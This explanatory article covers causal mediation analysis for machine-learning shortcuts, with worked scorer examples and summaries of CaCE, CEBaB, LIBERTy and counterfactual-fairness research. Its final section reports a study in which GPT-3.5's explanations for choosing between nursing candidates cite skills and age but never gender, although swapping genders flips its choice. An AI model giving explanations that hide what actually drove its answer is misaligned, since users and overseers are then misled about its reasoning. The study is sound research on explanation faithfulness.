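# Direct and mediated effects of a concept on model predictions

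## What total, direct and mediated effects are

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a résumé, a photograph or a sentence, and returns a prediction, such as a score, a label or the next word. People can usually describe the input by named properties, called concepts, such as an applicant's gender, a patient's age or the background of a photograph. A shortcut is a concept that predicts the label in the training data but either should not drive the model's prediction or will not predict the label once the model is in use. For example, if most of the pneumonia cases in the training data come from one hospital, the tag that hospital prints on its X-rays is a shortcut.

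People who find a shortcut usually try to remove it with a repair, meaning a change to the data, the training or the model's weights. Checking whether a repair worked is harder than it sounds, because a concept can affect the prediction by more than one route. A résumé scorer may use the gender entered on a form, but it may also use proxies, which are other concepts that carry information about gender, such as a first name or a sports club. A repair that only stops the scorer from using the form entry still leaves it able to use the proxies, and may even make it rely on them more.

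Causal mediation analysis separates these routes and measures the effect through each one. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it to answer questions about people, such as how much of a training programme's benefit comes from the extra homework it encourages. A mediator is a variable that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome, like homework in this example.

### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

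The standard example comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001). A drug treats a disease but gives some patients a headache. These patients tend to take aspirin, which may also act on the disease, or may strengthen or weaken the drug's effect. So the drug can affect the disease both directly and through aspirin.

Making this exact takes a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable arises from its causes and from noise. Write x for the drug (1 if the patient takes it, 0 if not), m for aspirin and y for recovery. Each u stands for everything else that matters to that variable:

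x = f_X(u_X)

m = f_M(x, u_M)

y = f_Y(x, m, u_Y)

An intervention overrides one of these equations and sets its variable by hand, leaving the others as they are. The result can differ greatly from a comparison of people who happen to have different values. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives an invented example of a system that decides which teachers to fire. It fires 5.8 percent of teachers with strong classes and 5.8 percent of teachers with weak ones, which looks fair. But school location affects both the classes and the firings. The system would fire 4.4 percent of teachers if all of them were assigned strong classes, and 13 percent if all were assigned weak ones. Being assigned a weak class therefore raises the chance of being fired by more than 8 percentage points, even though the raw comparison shows no difference.

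M(x) is the aspirin a patient would take if someone set the drug to x. Y(x, m) is the patient's outcome with the drug set to x and aspirin set to m. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome with the drug, but with the aspirin the patient would have taken without the drug.

### The five effects

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything downstream follows:

TE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

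Here E is the average over patients. The total effect is the number to use when deciding whether the drug helps people who keep using aspirin as they do now. It can also mislead, as in an older example Pearl recalls of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis, so the two effects oppose each other and a small total effect may hide a sizeable direct one.

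The controlled direct effect is the change when the cause changes and the mediator sits at one chosen value m for everybody:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

CDE(m) is defined separately for each m. In the drug example, CDE(0) is the drug's benefit if nobody takes aspirin, and CDE(1) is its benefit if everybody does. A doctor needs to know these effects before advising patients for or against aspirin.

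For the natural direct effect, each patient's mediator keeps the value it had before the change:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

Suppose the manufacturer finds a way to stop the headaches, and we want to know whether the drug would still work. Some patients would keep taking aspirin for other reasons, so no single aspirin level describes them all. We therefore need the natural direct effect to find out. When nothing confounds the variables, this effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each aspirin level is among untreated patients.

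The natural indirect effect, also called the mediated effect, leaves the cause alone and moves only the mediator:

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

To isolate the indirect effect, we would withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken had they been given the drug. This effect has no controlled version, because no fixed value of the mediator removes the direct effect.

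Path-specific effects extend the idea to any chosen set of routes. Let Z be the headache and W the aspirin. Suppose doctors also hand out aspirin along with the drug, and the headache itself slows recovery by spoiling sleep. To isolate the route from drug to headache to aspirin to recovery, Pearl feeds each equation the new value only along the chosen arrows and the old value everywhere else. The aspirin equation receives the new headache but the old drug status, and the recovery equation receives the resulting aspirin but the old headache. If recovery depends on the drug only through these two variables, the effect is

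E[Y(Z(0), W(0, Z(1)))] − E[Y(Z(0), W(0, Z(0)))]

where Y now takes headache and aspirin as its arguments, and W takes the drug and the headache. The headache has to hold two values at once, Z(1) for the aspirin equation and Z(0) for the recovery equation. That is harmless on paper but awkward in a patient, and Pearl shows that data on X, Z, W and Y cannot settle this particular effect even when all the noise terms are independent.

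In a linear model with m = αx + noise and y = βx + γm + noise, every direct effect equals β, the indirect effect is αγ, and the total effect is β + αγ. Social scientists relied on this arithmetic for decades, but it fails when the cause and the mediator interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Pearl gives the extreme case of a patient who takes aspirin only when on a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug does nothing without aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too. Yet the patient recovers on the drug, so the total effect is as large as it can be even though the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero.

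### Mediators in the world and mediators in the model

Unlike controlled effects, natural effects depend on outcomes such as Y(1, M(0)), which no trial can show for a patient, because observing how much aspirin the patient takes without the drug requires not giving the drug. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a crossover trial, where each patient gets both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. According to Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, researchers then left natural effects alone for nine years, until Pearl published conditions under which researchers can estimate them from ordinary data.

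The conditions include one that no experiment can guarantee. Roughly, how much aspirin a patient would take without the drug must be unrelated to how that patient would fare with the drug at any given level of aspirin. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, construct a case where this fails. Patients in a trial of ivermectin, a treatment for river blindness, can visit a clinic that handles its side effects. People outside the trial choose whether to buy ivermectin and have no clinic. Those who readily accept medical care are more likely to buy the drug outside the trial and to use the clinic inside it, so their choice in one situation helps predict their outcome in the other. In this case the data determine the controlled direct effects but not the natural one. Robins and his co-authors prefer to divide the treatment into parts that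 a future trial could give separately. In Pearl's example, such a trial might use a version of the drug that causes no headache.

How much this matters for a machine-learning model depends on what the mediator is. It may be another concept in the world that produced the input. For example, gender influences which hobby a person takes up, and the person lists that hobby on a résumé that the model scores. The mediator may also be a component of the network, such as a neuron (a unit that holds one number), an attention head (a unit that moves information between words) or a whole layer. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used the method to study gender bias in the language model GPT-2. They compare a neuron to the aspirin because the input changes the neuron, which then changes the output.

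The difficulty with natural effects mostly disappears for model components. A patient can't be observed both with and without a treatment, but anyone with access to the model can run the same sentence through it twice, store a neuron's value from one run and insert it into the other. This makes it possible to compute Y(1, M(0)). The difficulty remains for concepts in the world. The scorer can rate any résumé, including one from a man with a woman's hobbies, but someone still has to work out what this applicant's hobbies would have been had he been a woman, which access to the model doesn't reveal.

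The meaning of "direct" also differs between the two cases, because an effect is direct only relative to the mediators someone has listed, whether those are concepts or components. Suppose a scorer built as a neural network reads gender from the form. Gender's influence is then direct relative to hobbies, because it doesn't pass through them. Inside the network, the same influence passes through neurons and layers, so it may be entirely indirect when the mediator is a full layer.

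### A scorer with two inputs

An example small enough to work by hand shows how the definitions come apart. A scorer rates job applications from two entries: stated gender g, which is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and h, which is 1 if the applicant lists a certain hobby, say rugby. It learned from past decisions that favoured men, and its owners agree that gender should not count. The formula is

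f = 0.30 + 0.20g + 0.10h + 0.10gh

A woman scores 0.30 without rugby as a hobby and 0.40 with it, while a man scores 0.50 without it and 0.70 with it. Rugby raises a man's score by 0.20 but a woman's by only 0.10 because of the interaction, which is the last term of the formula. 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women have the hobby. We assume that gender causes this difference, with no hidden common cause.

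Apart from the controlled direct effects, everything comes from four averages.

- Men with men's hobbies: 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.66
- Women with women's hobbies: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.32
- Men with women's hobbies: 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.54
- Women with men's hobbies: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.38

The total effect of gender is 0.66 − 0.32 = 0.34. The natural direct effect is 0.54 − 0.32 = 0.22, between the controlled direct effects of 0.20 without the hobby and 0.30 with it. The natural indirect effect is 0.38 − 0.32 = 0.06.

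The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.28, while the total effect is 0.34. The difference of 0.06 is the interaction remainder, which equals the interaction coefficient, 0.10, times the shift in the hobby's frequency, 0.60. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (2022) gives a formula for it that uses all four averages, here 0.66 − 0.38 − 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.06. Epidemiologists call this quantity mediated interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) write in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that statisticians often treat it as a nuisance, though it can have its own clinical meaning.

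It also has a plain meaning in the scorer. Suppose that 20 percent of applicants would list rugby whatever their gender, 20 percent never would, and the other 60 percent would only as men. Someone in that 60 percent scores 0.30 as a woman and 0.70 as a man. Starting from the woman's score, changing the gender entry alone adds 0.20 and changing the hobby alone adds 0.10. The remaining 0.10 appears only when both change, so anyone who wants direct and mediated effects that add up to the total has to decide how to assign it.

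### Two conventions for the indirect effect

Many authors put it with the indirect effect. They define the indirect effect as the total minus the natural direct effect, or equivalently

E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

which in the scorer is 0.66 − 0.54 = 0.12. That is twice the 0.06 of Pearl's definition, from the same scorer and the same applicants. The difference lies in where gender stands while the hobby moves. Pearl's version holds it at 0 and the other at 1, where rugby is worth more.

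Both quantities go back to Robins and Greenland. In the notation of Robins and colleagues, the total effect splits either into a pure direct and a total indirect effect (0.22 + 0.12) or into a total direct and a pure indirect effect (0.28 + 0.06). A "pure" effect excludes the remainder, and a "total" direct or indirect effect includes it. Pearl's natural effects are the two pure ones. Some authors call the 0.12 the "natural indirect effect", which causes confusion. It is safer to keep that name for the 0.06 and call the 0.12 the total indirect effect.

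In the 2014 article, Pearl argues that defining the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect adds no information, and that the result does not describe the same change, from 0 to 1, as the other two effects. He does use the difference, though, to show how much of an effect depends on the mediator. In his invented training programme, the total gain in the pass rate is 46 percentage points and the natural direct effect is 32. The remaining 14 points, about 30 percent of the gain, would vanish if homework did not respond to the programme. But extra homework without the programme would yield only 3.5 points, about 8 percent of the gain, which is the share homework can explain alone. Both figures are correct, so a reader needs to know which definition produced the one reported, and with strong interaction the choice of definition can determine whether a mediator looks important.

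### Repairing the scorer

The owners now delete the gender entry and fit a new formula to the old scores, using the hobby alone and equal numbers of men and women. With one yes-or-no input, the best fit is the average old score in each hobby group. Four in five rugby players are men, so their average is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64. Among the others one in five is a man, and the average is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.34. The repaired scorer is therefore

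f' = 0.34 + 0.30h

The new scorer does not take gender as an input, so a man and a woman with the same hobby get the same score. But men still list rugby more often, so the total effect is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, men | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Average score, women | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Total effect | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Controlled direct effect, without the hobby | 0.20 | 0 |
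| Controlled direct effect, with the hobby | 0.30 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect | 0.22 | 0 |
| Natural indirect effect | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Interaction remainder | 0.06 | 0 |
| Total indirect effect | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The total effect has fallen by nearly half and the direct effect is gone. The mediated effect has tripled, or grown by half if the total indirect effect is the baseline. Rugby used to raise the prediction by 0.10 or 0.20, depending on the person, and now raises it by 0.30 for everyone. This happened because the refit assigned to the hobby much of the effect that the old formula had assigned to gender. This is rerouting, where the concept still moves the prediction after the repair, but along a path that carried less of the effect before.

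The benefit also differs between applicants, which the averages don't show. The effect of gender drops to zero for the 40 percent of applicants whose hobby does not depend on gender, but only from 0.40 to 0.30 for the other 60 percent.

The effects measured before the repair would have predicted its result if the owners had only blinded the scorer to gender. Pearl suggests something similar for human employers. If asking about gender is illegal and the employer has no other clue to it, any remaining preference is the indirect effect, which a policymaker can estimate in advance. Scoring everyone as a woman under the old formula leaves a gender effect of 0.06, the natural indirect effect, and scoring everyone as a man leaves 0.12, the total indirect effect. Refitting the scorer produced 0.18, which neither convention predicts, because both assume that the hobby keeps its old weight. That weight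 may well change when a model is retrained without one of its inputs.

So is the shortcut gone? Everyone can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about that.

One answer is no, because the total effect is what matters. Being a man still adds 0.18 to the average score, and an applicant has little reason to care which entry the points came from. The opposite answer is yes, because the direct effect is what matters and it is zero. On this view, the scorer only has to treat men and women with the same hobby alike, and it now does. A third answer is that we must first decide which paths are permitted. If rugby has nothing to do with the job, the 0.18 is as objectionable as the old gender entry; if h stood for a skill the job requires, some of it might be legitimate. The last answer is that we must trace the effect through the model's components, because inputs and outputs alone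 are not enough to judge by. A formula with one input has no components to trace, but some component of a neural network might still be inferring gender from the hobby and passing it on.

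## The view that the total effect decides

If the total effect decides, the repair of the scorer failed, because being a man still adds 0.18 to the average score. On this view, a shortcut is gone only if the prediction stays the same when the concept changes and everything it influences changes in response.

*CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2025) turns the view into a pass-or-fail test for machine unlearning, which removes the influence of some information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In the paper's example, a lender's model predicts default from income, credit score, home location and commute distance. A new policy forbids the use of location, so the lender removes it. Editing only the location entry now leaves the prediction unchanged, but when a real applicant moves house, the commute changes too, and so does the predicted risk. Retraining without the location column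 would not prevent this, just as refitting the scorer without gender did not.

Their test uses τ(x), the change in the prediction for person x when location changes and the commute changes as a result. The model passes if the average of |τ(x)| is at most a tolerance δ, which the people who set the policy choose.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, state the strictest version. Let X(z) be the input that would have existed had the concept Z taken the value z. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant when switching Z from one value to another never changes its output:

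f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from cases of probability zero. When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, this is the same condition as counterfactual fairness. There is also an argument from accuracy. Suppose Z and the label go together only because of a common cause, or because of how someone collected the data, and that this association changes once the model is in use. Under certain conditions on the causal structure, Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest error on the training distribution is also the best invariant predictor on the new one. So the same condition covers concepts that should not count and concepts that will stop predicting. A further attraction is that the total effect, unlike the direct one, does not depend on which mediators someone has listed.

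### The causal concept effect

In a table of loan applications, location is a column that anyone can edit. In an image or a text, a concept has no column. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the quantity to look for in that case:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is the image, f is the classifier, and "do" marks an intervention. This is the formula for the total effect, with the classifier's output as the outcome.

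They proposed it because popular concept scores measured correlation. One of these, TCAV, trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on images with the concept from those on images without it. This gives a direction in activation space that represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the network's score for that class would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

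Two correlated concepts can have nearly the same direction. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) describe a model whose output depends only on an animal's colour, with data in which 90 percent of the cats are white and 90 percent of the dogs are black. The direction for "cat" may lie close to the one for colour, so TCAV can wrongly link "cat" to the output. An intervention avoids this mistake because turning a white cat into a white dog would leave the output unchanged.

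Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network trained to tell whether the bar in an image was horizontal or vertical. They coloured 90 percent of the horizontal bars red but only 10 percent of the vertical ones. Given enough training data, the network made the same prediction when they recoloured a bar, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero. Colour still received a TCAV score of 1.0, the highest possible. With a 99-to-1 split, the network relied on colour and the true effect was 0.58, but comparing the average predictions for red and green bars gave 1.00.

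Most images are harder to alter than coloured bars, so the researchers trained a generative model to produce pairs of images that differ in one concept. On the bars with the 99-to-1 split, the model's better variant estimated the effect at 0.59. The researchers warn that such a generator can itself learn the correlations in its training data and, for instance, add cars when asked for bicycles.

Their procedure doesn't always match their formula, though, because it assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. This is harmless for the bars, since colour doesn't influence orientation. But they also discuss the effect of gender on a classifier that recognises doctors, where the ideal edit replaces each man with a woman dressed and positioned in the same way. If gender influences how doctors dress, this edit blocks the path through clothing, and the result is a direct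 effect relative to clothing.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by hand

The same question arises for text. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built the first large benchmark of human-written counterfactual texts for testing concept explanations. They used a version of the causal concept effect for a single input:

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

Here, u is the situation behind the text, one diner's experience of one restaurant, and x is the resulting review. The effect is how the prediction would have changed if the same experience had differed in one concept.

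They paid people to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Each edit changed one of four aspects (food, service, ambience or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned, and kept everything else constant. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people labelled the aspects in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99 percent of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched what the editor intended.

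These pairs can be used to compare changes in a model's predictions with changes in human ratings. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by 1.84 stars on average, and the prediction of a fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so service affected BERT's prediction too strongly. The explanation methods did much worse than BERT itself. A crude baseline, which found another review with the desired aspect labels and took the difference in predictions, matched or beat all of them.

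The effect of such an edit is a total effect if the four aspects do not influence one another. The causal graph that Abraham and colleagues draw has no arrows between the aspects, but this assumption is questionable for restaurants, because a loud room probably makes the ambience worse. In one of their illustrations, the editor adds noise to a review and leaves the excellent decor in place. If noise affects ambience, this edit measures the effect of noise with ambience held at its old value, which is a direct effect.

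Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, go further and write that human-written counterfactuals don't assess causal effects at all, only how well a method mimics human editing. That seems too harsh, because the edit does change the prediction by the measured amount. But we can't learn from the edit what else would have been different that evening.

### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

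LIBERTy, published in January 2026, supplies the rest of the story by inventing the world that the texts describe. For each dataset, Toker and colleagues write down a structural causal model with at least eight concepts, so they know every consequence of a change. In their CV-screening data, four of the equations are:

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise

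certificates = 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise

quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise

Concepts have whole-number codes (for example, 1 for a man and 0 for a woman), and the equations round each result to an allowed code. Gender affects quality only through education and its effects.

Take an invented woman with code 1 for both race and age, and suppose her noise is 0.5 for education and for experience. Her education is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Her experience is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.3, which also rounds to 1 and means 6 to 10 years. The counterfactual then takes three steps:

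1. Abduction: keep the noise that belongs to this applicant. With real data someone would have to infer it, but here the program recorded it when it created her.
2. Action: set gender to 1.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream. Education becomes 1.7 and rounds to 2, a master's degree. Experience becomes 1.6 and rounds to 2, or 11 to 25 years.

If the noise is 0 for certificates and 0.1 for quality, and the applicant has no volunteering in either case, she also gains a certificate and moves from "potential hire" to "recommended". Someone editing her CV by hand would have changed the word "woman" and left the bachelor's degree unchanged.

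GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024, then writes a personal statement for each version. Besides the concept values, it receives a persona and a template taken from real texts. These are the same for both versions and act as further noise. The temperature is zero so that random word choice doesn't add differences. The model under study then scores both statements, and the difference between the scores is the individual effect of gender on its prediction.

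The other two datasets work the same way. One contains interviews between nurses and a personnel department, and the model predicts whether the nurse experiences no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. The other contains posts from people describing their symptoms, and the model chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. In the symptom dataset, causation runs from the label to the concepts, because the disease produces the symptoms. Each of the three datasets has between 932 and 1,317 pairs.

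Toker and colleagues studied five models released before 2025. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and the small Qwen-2.5 on the generated data, and prompted Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o without fine-tuning them. They then tested how well eight explanation methods estimated the known effects. They scored seven of the methods on single texts, using an error measure (0 is perfect) and the share of pairs of effects that a method ordered correctly (1 is perfect).

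The best methods search for a similar existing text that already has the new concept value, much like the crude baseline for restaurant reviews. The best one measured similarity with a DeBERTa fine-tuned for the task, and reached an average error of 0.34 and an ordering score of 0.74. The next two matched texts by their predicted concepts. They had errors of 0.44 and 0.45, and both scored 0.69 on ordering. The best method's average error was lowered a little by the case where the model to explain was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, for which the error was 0.16. For GPT-4o, it was 0.48.

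Using a language model to write the counterfactual worked poorly, with an error of 0.55 and an ordering score of 0.49, although earlier work found it the best method on CEBaB. The difference makes sense if the earlier test rewarded minimal edits. Without the equations, a language model can only estimate what else would change, and telling it which concepts are mediators did not clearly help.

The same pairs show how strongly each model reacts to demographic concepts. The scores below sum the absolute changes in the three class probabilities, and the last row gives the effect on the true label.

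| | CV: gender | CV: race | CV: age | Violence: gender | Violence: race | Violence: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.432 | 0.715 | 0.613 | 1.192 | 0.350 | 0.758 |
| T5 | 0.398 | 0.742 | 0.513 | 0.743 | 0.421 | 0.512 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.503 | 1.314 | 0.691 | 1.045 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.283 | 0.374 | 0.397 | 0.227 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| GPT-4o | 0.208 | 0.417 | 0.355 | 0.594 | 0.724 | 0.300 |
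| True effect | 0.369 | 0.636 | 0.913 | 1.271 | 0.484 | 1.154 |

Toker and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that proprietary models are much less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to be. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model of the five, and in the violence data its reaction to race is the largest of any model and exceeds the true effect. Llama's low scores don't look specific to demographics, since it reacts about as weakly to a nurse's department (0.227). Neither model was given the training data, so there was no reason to expect them to match the true effects.

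Part of each score may also come from rewording. In one published pair, the second text removes a patient's slight weakness but also adds a sentence about how fulfilling the patient finds the job. A model that reacts to such differences will show some effect for every concept, so a total effect of exactly zero is hard to observe.

### Paths that cancel

A total effect near zero can hide two large effects that oppose each other, as with the birth-control pill and thrombosis. The violence data contain a partial example. Race and age enter the final equation with the same weight, −0.2. But race also influences the department a nurse works in, and that path contributes +0.2. Paths through the nurse's licence and seniority add about −0.1, so the total is −0.1 before rounding. For age, the indirect effects all have the same sign as the direct one, and the total is −0.54. As a result, race has the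 smallest true effect of the seven concepts in that dataset (0.484), while age has one of the largest (1.154).

Some of this problem comes from averaging. Suppose moving to the suburbs directly lowers the risk a lender predicts by 0.12, but also lengthens the commute for 60 percent of applicants, which raises their predicted risk by 0.20. The average effect is −0.12 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0, but the prediction falls by 0.12 for 40 percent of applicants and rises by 0.08 for the rest. Mazhar and Galhotra's test detects this because it averages absolute changes, which gives 0.096 here. Counterfactual invariance also detects it because it must hold for each individual. Veitch and colleagues point out that requiring only the same distribution of predictions under both values of the concept is a weaker condition.

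The harder case is when the paths cancel within each person. Someone who holds the total-effect view can accept the consequence. If moving house changes nobody's prediction, then location affects nobody, and it hardly matters that two parts of the model change the prediction in opposite directions.

That answer works only while the causal relationships in the world stay the same. If the lender's applicants start working from home, moving no longer changes their commute, so nothing offsets the direct effect of −0.12, even though the model hasn't changed. The guarantee about new data doesn't cover this case, because Veitch and colleagues assume that the causal relationships stay fixed and only the spurious association varies.

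Mazhar and Galhotra therefore also measure the influence along each path, and report that this reveals opposing effects that a single score hides. But they use these measurements only for diagnosis, and the total effect still decides whether a model passes. A model would pass if the effects along its paths cancelled exactly. Checking the separate paths even after a pass would be more cautious, but anyone who does so accepts that the total effect is not quite enough.

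Their experiments show that the total can be measured well when the causal graph is known. On two standard benchmarks with four unlearning methods, their test correctly identified which of two models had more remaining influence in 92 to 93 percent of cases, compared with at most 71 percent for existing checks. Checks that edit only the input itself passed every model whose remaining influence ran entirely through other features. Since the models were ranked by total influence, these results are evidence that the test estimates total influence, but they don't establish whether that is the right quantity to care about.

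### Effects that seem legitimate

A total effect can also be large for reasons that few people would object to. Veitch and colleagues describe a model that predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. The review's sentiment should not matter in itself, but a very enthusiastic customer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A predictor that is strictly invariant to sentiment has to ignore the extra detail.

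In the CV data, the equation for quality contains only education, experience, certificates and volunteering, all of which depend on gender, directly or through one another. A scorer that judged applicants perfectly would therefore fail the test, with a gender effect of 0.369. Race and age are the only concepts in the data that do not depend on gender, so a strictly invariant scorer could use only those two without adjustment.

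The scorer could avoid this by using the part of an applicant's education that gender does not explain, meaning the amount by which it exceeds what the equations predict for someone of that gender. A woman's master's degree would then count for more than that of an otherwise identical man. People would disagree about whether that is fair, and it requires equations that nobody has for real applicants.

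The more common reply is that such judgements should be made before the test. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide which associations are spurious, and Mazhar and Galhotra leave the choice of concept and tolerance to whoever sets the policy. If a lender considers commute distance a fair reason to charge more, its policy should not have banned all influence of location. This reply is good when the ban is total, as it may be for a hospital's tag on an X-ray, which should not affect a diagnosis by any route.

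This view is less convincing for gender in hiring, where an employer may want to forbid one path and allow another. A single total doesn't distinguish between paths, and adding a tolerance doesn't help, because it limits only the size of the effect. With δ set at 0.4 on the table's scale, the perfect judge of CVs would pass with an effect of 0.369, but so would a scorer that ignored education and changed its predictions by the same amount based on gender alone.

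## The view that the direct effect decides

A scorer that judged CVs perfectly would fail the total-effect test, but many people would find no fault with it. In their view, a model can be faulted only for its response to the concept itself, with everything else held fixed. Any effect of gender on an applicant's education happened before the model received the CV, so they would consider the shortcut gone once the direct effect is zero.

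American courts have also treated discrimination this way. Pearl cites a 1996 ruling in which a federal appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or age "and everything else had been the same". This test excludes any effect that sex has on hiring through qualifications. Pearl's natural direct effect is a literal translation of the test. For male applicants, it is the expected change in hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them.

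The usual example is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020) use in *Counterfactual fairness* to motivate their method. Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but the gap disappeared once researchers controlled for the department. Women had applied to the more competitive departments.

Direct effects also tend to be more stable than total effects. Pearl points out that a birth-control pill's direct effect on thrombosis is a biological relationship, while its total effect depends on how likely the women taking it are to become pregnant. Similarly, the lender's direct response to location stays the same when applicants start working from home.

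### What an edited test set measures

The most common way to measure a direct effect is to add or remove one feature in each test input and see how the prediction changes. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), an image generator adds or removes the suspected shortcut in every test image and leaves the target label unchanged. If the classifier's confidence differs strongly between the original and the edited copy, it has learned the shortcut.

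Which effect the average estimates depends on what happens to the other features. Take an invented classifier that detects collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the lung expand again, so a drain in the image predicts the diagnosis. Let d be 1 if the image shows a drain, and c be 1 if the lung looks collapsed:

f = 0.10 + 0.30d + 0.40c + 0.10dc

Suppose the lung looks collapsed in 60 percent of the test images without a drain and in 20 percent of those with one.

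- If we add a drain to every image that lacks one and leave each lung as it is, the score rises by 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.36 on average. This is the natural direct effect among the patients without a drain.
- If we erase the drain from every image that has one, the score falls by 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.32. This is the natural direct effect of removal among the patients with a drain.
- If we also edit the lungs, or select the images, so that every lung looks normal, the drain adds 0.30. If every lung looks collapsed, it adds 0.40. These are the two controlled direct effects.

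All four numbers describe the same classifier, so a reported "effect of the drain" is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which images the testers edited. The 2023 image study edits a balanced test set, where half the images have the shortcut, so its average mixes the effect of adding the shortcut with the effect of removing it.

The example also supports the direct-effect view. Suppose that giving drains to the untreated patients would lower their rate of visible collapse from 60 to 20 percent. The total effect of the drain on the score is then only 0.50 − 0.34 = 0.16, because the lungs look healthier. A classifier should respond to healthier lungs but not to the tube, and the total effect understates its response to the tube by more than half. The direct and total effects are equal for an artifact that changes nothing else, such as a hospital's printed tag.

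*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies the same kind of test to classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs. The shortcut is the view, the position from which the machine takes the X-ray. A generator produces a copy of each test image with a different view, and the researchers count how often the prediction crosses the 0.5 threshold. This test showed that the classifiers relied on the view, which had not been apparent from their accuracy. Adding such copies to the training data reduced the reliance without making the classifiers worse at detecting fluid. The researchers checked this result with a different generator, because the classifiers might only have adapted to the style of the one that made the training copies.

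A count of changed diagnoses is easy to understand but crude, because it includes a drop in score from 0.51 to 0.49 but not one from 0.95 to 0.55.

### Two candidates for a nursing job

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, applied the direct-effect view to language models. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man who was highly intelligent and compassionate, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. In 100 trials, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74 percent of the time. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills in 85 percent of trials, age in 62 percent and gender in none.

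The researchers then swapped the genders and left the rest of the text alone. Candidate A, now a woman, won 70 percent of the time. If gender had played no role, A would again have won about 26 percent. The explanations still never mentioned gender. One explanation from before the swap gave the 26-year-old woman's problem-solving skills as the reason for choosing her, and one from after the swap gave the 54-year-old woman's age and experience.

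To measure how often explanations mislead in this way, Matton and colleagues needed to compare the concepts that explanations cite with each concept's true effect. They chose direct effects because they expect an explanation to name the concepts that influenced the answer directly, rather than concepts that influenced other concepts. In their causal graph, concepts may affect one another as well as style and wording. The intervention changes one concept and fixes everything else at its value in the original question. For a single question, the resulting effect is both the natural direct effect and the controlled direct effect at those values.

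An answer to a multiple-choice question is a category, so they measure the change between two answer distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

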